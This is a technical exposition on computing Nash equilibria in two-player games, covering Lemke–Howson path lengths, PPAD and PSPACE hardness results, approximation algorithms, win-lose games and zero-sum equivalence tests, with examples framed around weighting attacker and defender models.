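| 10 | 00110110 | 00110110 |
| 12 | 01100110 | 00011110 |
| 14 | 01100011 | 00111100 |
| 16 | 00110011 | 01101100 |
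| 18 | 00011011 | 01111000 |
| 20 | 00001111 | 11110000 |

The first pivot drops label 1 in the first polytope and picks up label 5. In the second polytope, label 5 belongs to the sixth side, so the second pivot removes the sixth digit of 00001111. That leaves the 1 in the fifth place on its own, and the new 1 goes to its left, giving 00011011. In the first string, the ones have to move from the left half to the right half, but they take a long route. By pivot 8 they are almost there, and then some of them move back to the left.

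**The recurrence.** The detour contains the whole path of a smaller game. With d = 2 and missing label 1, the first string goes from 1100 to 0110 to 0011, while the second goes through the same strings in the opposite order. Reversing each of these strings, putting a 0 in front and adding 110 at the end gives the part of the table from pivot 8 to pivot 12.

In general, let a(d) be the number of vertex pairs on the path for missing label 1. The path consists of an opening stretch of b(d) pairs, a copy of the path for d − 2, and a mirror image of the opening stretch. Let c(d) be the number of pairs that remain after the opening stretch. Then

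a(d) = b(d) + c(d), c(d) = a(d−2) + b(d) and b(d) = a(d−2) + c(d−2).

The last equation holds because the opening stretch is also made of pieces of paths for d − 2. Starting with b(2) = 2, c(2) = 3 and a(2) = 5, the equations give b(4) = 8, c(4) = 13 and a(4) = 21. These are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. A path with 21 pairs has 20 pivots. Raising d by 2 moves three places along the sequence, so the length grows like φ^(3d/2), or about 2.06^d, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio.

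Other labels can give shorter paths, but these are also made up of such paths joined end to end. For instance, with d = 8 and missing label 4, the path is two copies of the 20-pivot path above, for a total of 40 pivots. The best label splits the game roughly in half this way, so even the shortest path grows like φ^(3d/4), or about 1.43^d.

| d | Pivots with the worst label | Pivots with the best label |
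| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 88 | 16 |
| 8 | 376 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,596 | 68 |
| 12 | 6,764 | 176 |

The 2006 paper lists the lengths 4, 10, 16, 42, 68 and 178, which belong to missing label 3d/2. When d is a multiple of 4, label d/2 takes two fewer pivots. The tables in Savani's doctoral thesis, *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, confirm this for d = 4 and d = 8.

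With the best starting label, the algorithm takes 3,192 pivots on these games at d = 20, about 126 million at d = 50 and about 10¹⁶ at d = 100. At a million pivots a second, the run at d = 100 would take roughly 350 years.

### Blocking the easy way out

These square games are hard only for Lemke–Howson. Their single equilibrium uses every strategy, so a program that guesses full supports and solves the resulting linear equations finds it immediately.

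Savani and von Stengel therefore extended the construction to d × 2d games. In every equilibrium, the row player uses all d rows and the column player uses d of the 2d columns. The number of column supports that belong to an equilibrium grows like 2.414^d/√d, while the number of column supports of size d grows like 4^d/√d. If the columns are shuffled randomly, a program that tests supports of size d needs about 0.7 × 1.66^d attempts on average, or nearly 18,000 at d = 20. The shortest Lemke–Howson paths are as long as in the square games. Someone who knows how the games were built can find an equilibrium in at most 2d + 1 specially chosen pivots, but this method doesn't help with other games.

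### Morris's paths and imitation games

Walter Morris had already found exponentially long paths on dual cyclic polytopes in 1994. His paths use a single polytope with d dimensions and 2d sides, on which each label from 1 to d appears twice. This corresponds to a symmetric game, one that stays the same when the players exchange roles, and the path leads to an equilibrium in which both use the same mixture. The result at first seemed to have little bearing on Lemke–Howson, because Morris's games also have pure equilibria in which the players choose different strategies, and the ordinary algorithm reaches one of these in two or three pivots.

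Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky found a way to remove the shortcut. In their imitation games, the row player has an arbitrary payoff matrix C, and the column player gets 1 for choosing the strategy with the same number as the row player's and 0 otherwise. In any equilibrium of this game, the column player's mixed strategy is also a symmetric equilibrium strategy of the symmetric game in which the row player has matrix C.

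The paths also correspond. Because the column player's matrix is the identity, P is a cube, and moving along an edge only exchanges the label of row i for that of column i, or the reverse. The moves in P translate between the two sets of labels, and the moves in Q follow the path on Morris's single polytope. Long paths on that polytope therefore become long Lemke–Howson paths, and the game has none of the pure equilibria that provided the shortcut.

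The length of Morris's longest paths for d is about the length for d − 4 plus twice the length for d − 2. With the best label, the length grows like (1 + √2)^(d/4), or about 1.25^d. This growth is slower than in the games built from two cyclic polytopes, but the proof is simpler.

Imitation games are square, and those built from Morris's polytopes again have a single equilibrium that uses every strategy. In a unit vector game, each column of one player's matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and several columns may have the 1 in the same row. Savani and von Stengel repeated Morris's labels this way to build d × 3d games that are hard for both methods. The table compares the four families, leaving out constant factors.

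| Family | Size | Pivots with the best label | Supports tested on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two cyclic polytopes | d × d | 1.43^d | 1 |
| Two cyclic polytopes, extended | d × 2d | 1.43^d | 1.66^d |
| Imitation games from Morris's polytopes | d × d | 1.25^d | 1 |
| Unit vector games | d × 3d | 1.25^d | 3.90^d/√d |

The last column assumes that the program tests only supports in which both players use d strategies.

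A small change to these matrices can also make a game very easy for Lemke–Howson. In a permutation game, one player's matrix is the identity and the other's is the identity with its rows shuffled. If the shuffle forms a single cycle, as a random shuffle does with probability 1/n, the only equilibrium uses all n strategies. A program that tests small supports first takes exponential time to find it, while Lemke–Howson adds strategies one at a time and finds it in 2n pivots, the fewest possible.

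### How likely a slow run is in practice

The Savani–von Stengel games depend on very precise payoffs. Powers of t up to t^d differ enormously in size, and Savani and von Stengel report numerical problems when pivoting on the resulting matrices in floating point. Using points on a different curve, built from sines and cosines, they found a 6 × 6 example with whole-number payoffs between −333 and 333. On this game, the algorithm takes 88 pivots with the worst label and 16 with the best. Ickstadt and colleagues call the dependence on precise payoffs "numerical brittleness" and conclude that such games are unlikely to arise in practice.

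Gatti and colleagues found that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, perturbations of 10⁻¹⁰ were enough to make the games easy to solve approximately. If no payoff changes by more than δ, then at an equilibrium of the perturbed game, neither player can gain more than 2δ in the original game by switching strategy. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this error is negligible for scores measured on a few hundred prompts.

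Random covariant games stayed hard after the same treatment, so they are a more realistic concern than the constructed games. More generally, *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) recounts that finding an equilibrium remains hard in the worst case even after random perturbations of the payoffs.

Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that fully random games are very likely to have an equilibrium with small supports, which a search can find quickly. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) covers random games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Its method tests small supports first and runs Lemke–Howson only if they all fail, and its expected running time is polynomial in the size of the game. Neither result directly shows that Lemke–Howson alone is fast on random games.

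In a restricted game with about ten models on each side, the ceiling of 8,006 pivots is low enough that the user need not worry about how the choice of label affects speed. With dozens or hundreds of models, it helps to limit the number of pivots and change the label when a run exceeds the limit. The limit should be well above twice the expected support size, and raising it after each round of labels avoids spending too long on one bad path. If every label in a game with a few dozen strategies reaches a limit of many thousands of pivots, the first thing to check is the arithmetic. Rounding errors or a poor tie-breaking rule can make a run loop, and either is a more likely cause than a game of the Savani–von Stengel kind.

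## What theory says about finding equilibria quickly

Lemke–Howson can be exponentially slow on the Savani–von Stengel games, but guessing full supports solves the square ones immediately. Complexity theory has not settled whether every algorithm must be slow on some games. It does show that a fast method for bimatrix games would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Here "fast" means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.

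A game always has an equilibrium, so the problem is to find one. This makes it different from the best-known hard problems, the NP-complete ones, which involve deciding whether a solution exists. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that a search problem with a guaranteed, easily checked solution cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt. In 1994 Papadimitriou introduced PPAD, a class of problems based on the same kind of path argument that proves Lemke–Howson works.

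### End-of-Line and the class PPAD

An instance of End-of-Line is a directed graph whose vertices are all the strings of n bits. The graph is too large to list, so the input is two small circuits, S and P. For each string, S computes a candidate successor and P computes a candidate predecessor. There is an arc from v to w if S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Every vertex then has at most one arc in and one arc out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The all-zeros string has an arc out and none in. The task is to find any other end of a path.

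A solution to End-of-Line must exist, because the path from the all-zeros string has to stop somewhere. Following that path may take up to 2ⁿ steps. PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated into End-of-Line in polynomial time.

The Lemke–Howson path fits this description directly. Kontogiannis and colleagues encode each pair (x, y) as a string with two bits for every label. In a suitable order, the first half marks the strategies in use and the second half marks the best responses. For the example game with missing label 2, the strings are:

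| Pivots made | Strategies in use | Best responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 00000 | 00000 |
| 1 | 01000 | 00001 |
| 2 | 01001 | 00101 |
| 3 | 01101 | 00111 |
| 4 | 01111 | 01111 |

The artificial equilibrium is the all-zeros string, and the two halves of the string match again when the path reaches an equilibrium. Of the 1,024 possible strings, eight lie on the two paths for this label and the other 1,016 are isolated. The circuits S and P first check that a string describes a valid pair, then carry out one pivot with the ratio test.

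End-of-Line also needs a direction for each arc, computed from the current pair alone. The determinant D, which we used to explain the index, gives this direction. At a pair in the middle of a path, we compute D with one of the two copies of the duplicate label in the missing label's row. Dropping that copy leads forward along the path if D is positive and back if D is negative. Equilibria with index −1 are then the starts of paths, called sources, and those with index +1 are the ends, called sinks. Small changes to the payoffs, like the powers of ε in the lexicographic test, handle degenerate games. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is therefore in PPAD.

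### PPAD-completeness and what it leaves open

The converse is much harder to prove. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed how to turn any End-of-Line instance into a three-player game whose equilibria reveal an end of a line. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then did the same with two players. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is therefore PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it.

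These proofs divide a cube into many small cubes and colour them with four colours, so that a thin tube of coloured cubes follows each line and all four colours meet only at the ends. The colours define a continuous function whose approximate fixed points lie where the four colours meet. A circuit of simple arithmetic gates computes this function, and a game simulates the circuit, with the players' probabilities as the values on its wires.

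A polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria of bimatrix games would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time, including computing approximate fixed points of continuous functions. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, say that PPAD-hardness is generally accepted as strong evidence that no such algorithm exists.

PPAD-completeness is only evidence that no fast algorithm exists. An equilibrium is easy to check, so if P equalled NP, finding one would be easy too. Proving that no fast algorithm exists would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which remains open. A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the question, since PPAD problems could still be easy. PPAD-completeness also concerns the worst case as games grow without limit, so it does not rule out solving small games quickly.

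### Finding the equilibrium at the end of a given path

Any end of any line solves End-of-Line, but Lemke–Howson finds the end of the particular line that starts at (0, 0). *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2018) proved that finding the equilibrium at the end of that line is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

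A program can follow the path while storing only the current pair, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also as hard as anything in PSPACE. In a computation that uses n bits of memory, each state of the memory is a string and leads to one next state. The computation can be made reversible, so that each state also has only one predecessor. Its run is then a line whose last state contains the result. A fast way to find the end of this line would therefore give the result of a computation that may take exponentially many steps.

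This does not conflict with PPAD-completeness, because the two problems accept different answers. In the example game, any of the three equilibria solves the problem of finding an equilibrium, but only ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)) solves the problem of finding the one Lemke–Howson reaches when the missing label is 2. Anyone can quickly check that a strategy pair is an equilibrium, but no short proof is known, in general, that it lies at the end of the path from (0, 0) rather than another path.

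The PSPACE result is stronger than a proof that long paths exist, because the equilibrium at the end of a long path can sometimes be found quickly without following the path. In the square Savani–von Stengel games, for example, guessing full support finds it. Goldberg and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can find the endpoint in every game unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time.

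They also had to show that no choice of missing label makes the problem easy. Their game contains two copies of a smaller game that encodes the line, plus two extra strategies for each player. At least one copy does not contain the strategy that receives the Lemke–Howson bonus, whichever strategy that is. At the start of the path, the extra strategies have high probability, which keeps that copy in a simple state with a known solution. As their probability falls, the copy switches to the encoded problem and its solution moves along the line to the end. Every missing label therefore leads to an equilibrium that reveals the same endpoint.

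Other homotopy methods are just as hard to shortcut, including the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which gradually changes a game with obvious best choices into the game of interest. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium it selects is also PSPACE-complete, even with two players. In the worst case, the path reverses direction exponentially many times. The 2 × 2 example had a reversal of this kind when the bonus fell to 1 and then rose to 2.

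### Asking for an equilibrium with index +1

An equilibrium found from (0, 0) always has index +1. In September 2026, Kontogiannis and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium with index +1 in a nondegenerate game is complete for PPADS, a class defined like PPAD except that the answer must be a sink. In the example game, the conditions narrow the answers as follows.

| What the solver must find | Accepted equilibria, by row player's mixture | Complexity |
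| --- | --- | --- |
| Any equilibrium | (1, 0, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 3/5, 2/5) | PPAD-complete |
| An equilibrium with index +1 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 3/5, 2/5) | PPADS-complete |
| The end of the path for label 2 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | PSPACE-complete |

Every sink is also a valid answer to End-of-Line, so PPADS contains PPAD. Nobody knows whether PPADS is strictly larger. If it is, requiring an equilibrium of index +1 makes the problem harder, although Lemke–Howson finds one without extra work.

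Half of the proof follows from the direction rule above. Under that rule, the sinks of the Lemke–Howson graph are exactly the equilibria with index +1, so a program that finds sinks also finds these equilibria.

For the other direction, Kontogiannis and colleagues turn an arbitrary line problem into a game while keeping track of which ends are sinks. Earlier reductions do not guarantee this, because they may merge fixed points of opposite sign or create new ones. The new reduction has four stages:

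1. Place the vertices of the graph along the diagonal of a grid and draw each arc as a horizontal segment followed by a vertical one. Where two routes cross, reconnect them so that each continues along the other's route without touching it.
2. Give grid points on a route the vector (0, 1), points just to its left (1, 0), and nearly all others (−1, −1). Interpolate between these vectors inside small triangles. The three vectors sum to zero, so the resulting field is zero only at the centre of a triangle with all three, and such triangles occur only at the ends of routes. The sign of a determinant there distinguishes sinks from sources.
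3. Build a circuit that moves each point a short distance along this field, so that its fixed points are the zeros. The circuit uses only linear operations and maxima. The equation z = max(0, ℓ) means that z and z − ℓ are both nonnegative and at least one of them is zero, so the circuit becomes a linear complementarity problem.
4. Convert this problem into an imitation game, in which the column player wins by matching the row player, and change the payoffs slightly to remove degeneracy.

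The determinant keeps its sign through all these stages, so every equilibrium with index +1 leads back to a sink. The reconnections in the first stage preserve the sources and sinks but may change which source leads to which sink. This doesn't affect the argument here, but it would invalidate a proof about the end of a particular line. Goldberg and colleagues avoided the problem by working in three dimensions, where lines can pass each other without crossing.

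### Approximate equilibria

A trainer may not need an exact equilibrium. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player's regret is the amount they could gain by switching to a best response. An ε-equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies in which neither player's regret is greater than ε, so an exact equilibrium is the case ε = 0.

Dividing the row player's payoffs by 6 and the column player's by 4 brings the example game into this range. When the players choose row 2 and column 2, the row player's gain from switching to row 3 falls from 1 to 1/6. The column player cannot gain by switching, so the pair is a 1/6-equilibrium.

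An ε-equilibrium may give a small probability to a very bad strategy, since this hardly changes the player's average payoff. A well-supported ε-equilibrium rules this out by requiring every strategy in use to earn within ε of the best payoff. Batziou and colleagues cite a method that turns any (ε²/8)-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium in polynomial time. To guarantee with this method that every strategy in use earns within 0.1 of the best payoff, the solver would need a 0.00125-equilibrium.

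Finding an equilibrium remains hard even if a small error is allowed. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) recounts that finding a (1/n)-equilibrium of an n × n game is PPAD-hard. An algorithm that found an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in n and 1/ε would therefore solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

If ε stays fixed as the game grows, a search over small supports can find an ε-equilibrium in less than exponential time, as Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003. Their proof starts from an exact equilibrium. They draw about (log n)/ε² strategies at random from each player's mixture and have each player mix equally over the draws. With enough draws, the expected payoffs barely change, so the result is probably an ε-equilibrium. At least one ε-equilibrium therefore has this form, and a program can find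 it by trying all such mixtures. The search takes time n^(O((log n)/ε²)), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It is mainly of theoretical interest because, with 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.1, (log n)/ε² is already about 690.

Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, for some fixed ε, no method is much faster if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, an assumption known as ETH for PPAD. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended the result to errors that shrink as the game grows but stay well above 1/√n. The dependence on 1/ε² in the exponent is then essentially unavoidable.

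Golowich's result also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which states that a certain PPAD-hard system of conditions stays hard even if a solver may violate a small fixed fraction of them. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since announced a proof of the conjecture, dated 25 September 2026. That leaves ETH for PPAD as the main assumption.

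In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude each refuted the original exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT, by finding a faster algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) considers what could replace it. The version of ETH for PPAD has not been refuted so far. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, and ETH for PPAD already allows for savings of that size.

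### From 1/3 to 0.3095 in polynomial time

How small an error can a polynomial-time algorithm guarantee in every bimatrix game? A guarantee of 1/2 takes three steps, which Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published in 2006:

1. Pick any row i, and find a best response j to it.
2. Find a row k that is a best response to column j.
3. Let the row player mix equally between rows i and k, and let the column player use column j.

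The row player puts half of their probability on a best response and can lose at most 1 on the other half, so their regret is at most 1/2. Column j is a best response to row i, which the row player uses half the time, so the column player's regret is also at most 1/2. Starting from row 2 in the example game, the method picks column 2 and then row 3. After rescaling, the regrets are 1/12 and 1/8, well below the worst-case bound of 1/2.

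In 2008 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis lowered the guarantee to 0.3393 by treating the larger of the two regrets as a function to minimise. Their method solves a series of linear programs and stops when no small change to the two mixtures would reduce this function further. The resulting pair may still have a large regret. But the last linear program also gives each player a second strategy, and mixing it with the first can lower the regret. In 2023, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis changed the mixing step to reach 1/3. (This guarantee and the others based on the same approach hold up to an extra error δ, which the user can make as small as desired at the cost of more computation.)

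The 2023 method does no better than 1/3 on some games, so a sharper analysis could not improve its guarantee. In October 2026, Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* lowered the guarantee to about 0.30954 with a better construction.

Their new step fixes one player's mixture and chooses the other's to minimize the larger of the two players' regrets. If the row player's mixture x is fixed, the column player's best payoff against x is constant, and both players' payoffs are linear in the column player's mixture y, so a linear program can find the best y. The program also gives a new strategy for the row player, which can be fixed in the next round.

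The algorithm starts from the second strategies that the Tsaknakis–Spirakis method produces and runs two rounds of this step for each player, which gives four candidate pairs. A fifth comes from searching for the best mixtures of each player's first and second strategies. The algorithm returns the candidate with the smallest maximum regret. To prove the guarantee, Li and Li assume that all five candidates have a larger regret than claimed and derive inequalities that cannot all hold.

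OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. The work began after Davit Gondauri sent a message about a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, only negligibly below 1/3.

Symmetric games allow a slightly better guarantee. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.2929, with both players using the same mixture. It solves a series of zero-sum games. The first gives a mixture that either is good enough or earns a reasonable payoff against every opposing strategy. In the second case, later games find strategies that, when mixed in, limit how much the best responses can gain. Guaranteeing 0.3 takes at most 13 of these steps.

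The guarantees get worse with more players. For three players, the best is about 0.5, according to *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (2026). The classical guarantee for m players is 1 − 1/m, which approaches the trivial value of 1 as m grows. Deng and colleagues showed that this is partly unavoidable. If ETH for PPAD holds, for any fixed error below 1 there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error.

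For someone weighting trained models, an error of 0.31 is usually too large. If the attacker's payoff is its success rate, then in a 0.31-equilibrium the attacker could still gain up to 31 percentage points by switching to another saved model. The new algorithms often do better than their guarantees, but so does Lemke–Howson, and it returns an exact equilibrium when it finishes.

### Games with payoffs of 0 and 1

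A trainer who scores each encounter as a success or a failure gets a win-lose game, in which every payoff is 0 or 1. If exactly one player wins in each cell, the payoffs sum to 1 and linear programming solves the game. But win-lose games that also have cells where both players win or both lose are as hard to solve as games with arbitrary payoffs. Researchers proved this first for exact equilibria, and in 2007 for approximate equilibria whose error shrinks like a power of 1/n.

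Many of these hard games have a large number of 1s, but games with few 1s can be hard too. A game is k-sparse if each row and each column of both matrices has at most k nonzero entries. Polynomial-time algorithms for 2-sparse win-lose games have existed since 2006. Batziou and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of a 3-sparse win-lose game is PPAD-hard, again for errors that shrink like a power of 1/n. In a 100 × 100 3-sparse win-lose game, each matrix has at most 300 ones among its 10,000 entries.

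Their proof starts from a game between 2n small players, n on each side, with two actions each, and represents it as a game between two players. The row player gets a pair of rows for every small player on one side, and the column player gets a pair of columns for every small player on the other. Extra strategies, with payoffs of up to 8, create a version of matching pennies that forces both players to spread their probability equally over the pairs. How a player divides the probability within a pair represents the corresponding small player's choice. A series of changes then reduces all the payoffs to 0 and 1 without adding too many nonzero entries to any row or column.

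Sparsity does help if a fixed error is acceptable. For any fixed ε and any fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries per row and column, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium, but its running time grows quickly as ε shrinks.

Random win-lose games are easier: the 2025 method from the previous section solves them exactly in expected polynomial time, for a broad range of probabilities that a payoff is 1. The hard 3-sparse games have their few 1s in carefully chosen positions, which independent random payoffs are unlikely to produce. The result for random games does not automatically apply to scores from trained models, because those scores are not independent. A strong attacker, for example, tends to succeed against many defenders.

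## Choosing between Lemke–Howson and another method

Lemke–Howson finds one equilibrium of any bimatrix game, and the user has little control over which one. Linear programming is better when the game is zero-sum or equivalent to a zero-sum game. For other games, the right method depends on the size of the matrices and on whether the user wants one equilibrium, all of them, or the best one by some measure.

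### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the column player wants the row player's payoff to be as small as possible. If the row player uses x, the worst payoff they can get is the smallest entry of xᵀA. A linear program finds the mixture that makes this worst case as good as possible:

maximise v, subject to (xᵀA)_j ≥ v for every column j, x ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + x_m = 1.

The column player solves the mirror image, which limits the most the row player can get:

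minimise u, subject to (Ay)_i ≤ u for every row i, y ≥ 0 and y₁ + … + y_n = 1.

For any x and y, the payoff xᵀAy is a weighted average of the entries of xᵀA and also of the entries of Ay. It therefore lies between the smallest entry of xᵀA and the largest entry of Ay, so v cannot exceed u. At an equilibrium, the best-response condition makes v, u and the payoff equal. The two programs therefore have the same optimum, called the value of the game, and every equilibrium consists of a solution to each.

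The solutions are also interchangeable, meaning that if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so is (x, y′). Playing x earns the row player at least the value against any column, and y′ holds the row player to at most the value with any row. When x is played against y′, the row player therefore gets exactly the value, and neither player can gain by switching. General-sum games usually lack this property. In the 3 × 2 example game, x = (1, 0, 0) and y = (1/3, 2/3) come from different equilibria, and when they are played together, the row player can gain 1 by switching to row 2.

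Someone solving a zero-sum game between saved attackers and defenders therefore doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium the solver returns. Most solvers also report the dual solution, so one run gives both x and y.

### Games equivalent to a zero-sum game

Some general-sum games have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. As described earlier, adding a constant to one row of B leaves the column player's best responses unchanged. Adding a constant to one column of A, or multiplying A by a positive number α, likewise leaves the row player's unchanged. So a game is equivalent to a zero-sum game if, for some α > 0, αA + B is the sum of a row term and a column term:

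α·a_ij + b_ij = r_i + c_j for every i and j.

Subtracting c_j from each entry of αA and r_i from each entry of B then gives two matrices that are negatives of each other.

We can find α by computing d_ij(M) = m_ij − m_i1 − m_1j + m_11 for both matrices. These numbers are all zero exactly when M is a row term plus a column term, so the condition is α·d_ij(A) + d_ij(B) = 0 in every cell. Any cell where d_ij(A) is not zero determines α. If every d_ij(A) is zero, the row player's best row does not depend on the column player's choice, so no solver is needed.

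Here is a game between a defender, who chooses the row, and an attacker, who chooses the column.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence 1 | 9, 1 | 3, 5 |
| Defence 2 | 4, 6 | 8, 0 |
| Defence 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 1 |

The two players divide a total of 10, but attack 2 costs the attacker 2 to launch. In the second column, d is 10 and 6 for the last two rows of A and −10 and −6 for the same rows of B, so α = 1 works. Indeed, every row of A + B is (10, 8). Subtracting 10 from the first column of A and 8 from the second gives −B, so the defender can act as if the only aim were to keep the attacker's payoff low:

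minimise w, subject to x₁ + 6x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ w and 5x₁ + x₃ ≤ w, with x a mixed strategy.

The solution is x = (1/3, 0, 2/3) with w = 7/3, and the attacker's program gives y = (2/3, 1/3). In the original game, the defender gets 7 and the attacker gets 7/3. By contrast, the 3 × 2 example game from the earlier sections fails the test because its second row requires α = −1 and its third requires α = 1/3.

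Measured scores will rarely pass the test exactly. If αA + B differs from r_i + c_j by at most δ in every cell, the solution of the zero-sum game gives the row player no regret in the original game and the column player at most 2δ. This may be good enough when the scores are noisy.

### Who gets the guarantee

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In a game that is only equivalent to a zero-sum game, this may hold for just one player. In the game above, the attacker's matrix is unchanged, so the attacker's mixture still guarantees 7/3. The defender's mixture gives the defender 23/3 against attack 1 but only 17/3 against attack 2. The attacker is indifferent between the two attacks at the equilibrium, so it could always use attack 2 without lowering its own payoff.

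A defender who wants a guaranteed payoff should instead solve the first linear program above with their own matrix A, whatever the attacker's payoffs are. In this example, the solution is defence 3, which earns 7 against either attack. The guaranteed payoff can be pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the attacker cared only about hurting the defender.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) applies the equivalence to a defender who must distinguish attacks from normal use. The attacker gains R(v) from an attack v and loses c_d if the defender detects it. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus the expected loss from false alarms. Normal users do not act strategically, so this loss depends only on the defender's choice of classifier, and the test succeeds with α = 1. The defender's payoff is therefore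 the same in every equilibrium, and the equilibrium strategy guarantees it, but the attacker's payoff can vary.

Dritsoula and colleagues showed that the defender does not need all 2^N ways of classifying N possible attacks, and loses nothing by using only N + 1 threshold classifiers, which flag every attack whose reward is above some level. This makes the game small enough for a linear program. Apart from the ends of the range, the defender uses the threshold at reward r_i with probability (r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d, so an attacker who moves up from r_{i−1} to r_i gains exactly as much in reward as they lose through a higher chance of detection. The attacker imitates the distribution of normal behaviour, but only among the more rewarding attacks.

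This result depends on the assumption that the defender gains as much from a detection as the attacker loses. If the defender gained k times as much as the attacker lost, the test would still succeed after multiplying the attacker's payoffs by α = k. The test would fail if this ratio varied from one attack to another. It would also normally fail under the training rewards of Paulus and colleagues, because their attacker also writes the harmless prompts and earns a reward when the defender deflects them.

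### The strongly polynomial algorithm of November 2026

Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but its number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the input. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that such a bound is only weakly polynomial. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one existed was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) gave one for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries in each row, or at most two in each column.

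On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves any linear program. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the algorithm is deterministic and that the proof assistant Lean has checked the key results. The number of operations needed to solve an m × n zero-sum game is now bounded by a polynomial in m and n, however many digits the payoffs have. This makes little practical difference to someone training models, because success rates measured on a few hundred prompts have only a few digits. But it sharpens the contrast between zero-sum games and general-sum games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

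OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day, by constructing polytopes in which no reasonably short path of edges connects certain vertices. A simplex method that only moves from vertex to vertex therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every linear program. Huiberts thinks this has limited practical relevance. The smallest such polytope has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and real solvers use techniques such as perturbing the constraints. She and her colleagues had already shown that such perturbation gives polynomial running time. Simplex solvers therefore remain a reasonable choice for zero-sum matrix games.

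Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a related advance, a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, the players see the whole state at every move, and chance may affect what happens next. Solving them as matrix games by linear programming was impractical because the payoff matrix would usually need exponentially many rows.

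### Enumerating supports

If the game is general-sum and fails the test, support enumeration is the simplest alternative to Lemke–Howson. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, gives the procedure for nondegenerate games, where both supports must have the same size k:

1. Take a set of k rows and a set of k columns.
2. Solve linear equations for the y that gives these rows equal payoffs and the x that gives these columns equal payoffs.
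3. Reject the pair if the equations have no solution or any probability is negative.
4. Reject it if some other row or column earns more. Otherwise, (x, y) is an equilibrium.
5. Repeat for every pair of sets and every k up to the smaller of m and n.

In the 3 × 2 example game, rows 1 and 3 with both columns cannot be the supports of an equilibrium, for two separate reasons. Rows 1 and 3 earn the same when y = (1/2, 1/2), but each then earns 3 while row 2 earns 7/2. Making the columns equally good would require x₁ = 3/2 and x₃ = −1/2, which are not probabilities.

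The number of pairs to test is C(m+n, n) − 1, which is 9 for the example game, 184,755 for a 10 × 10 game and about 138 billion for a 20 × 20 game. At 10 microseconds per pair, testing them all takes about two seconds for the 10 × 10 game and 16 days for the 20 × 20 game. In a degenerate game, the equations may have infinitely many solutions and the supports in an equilibrium may differ in size, so this version can miss equilibria.

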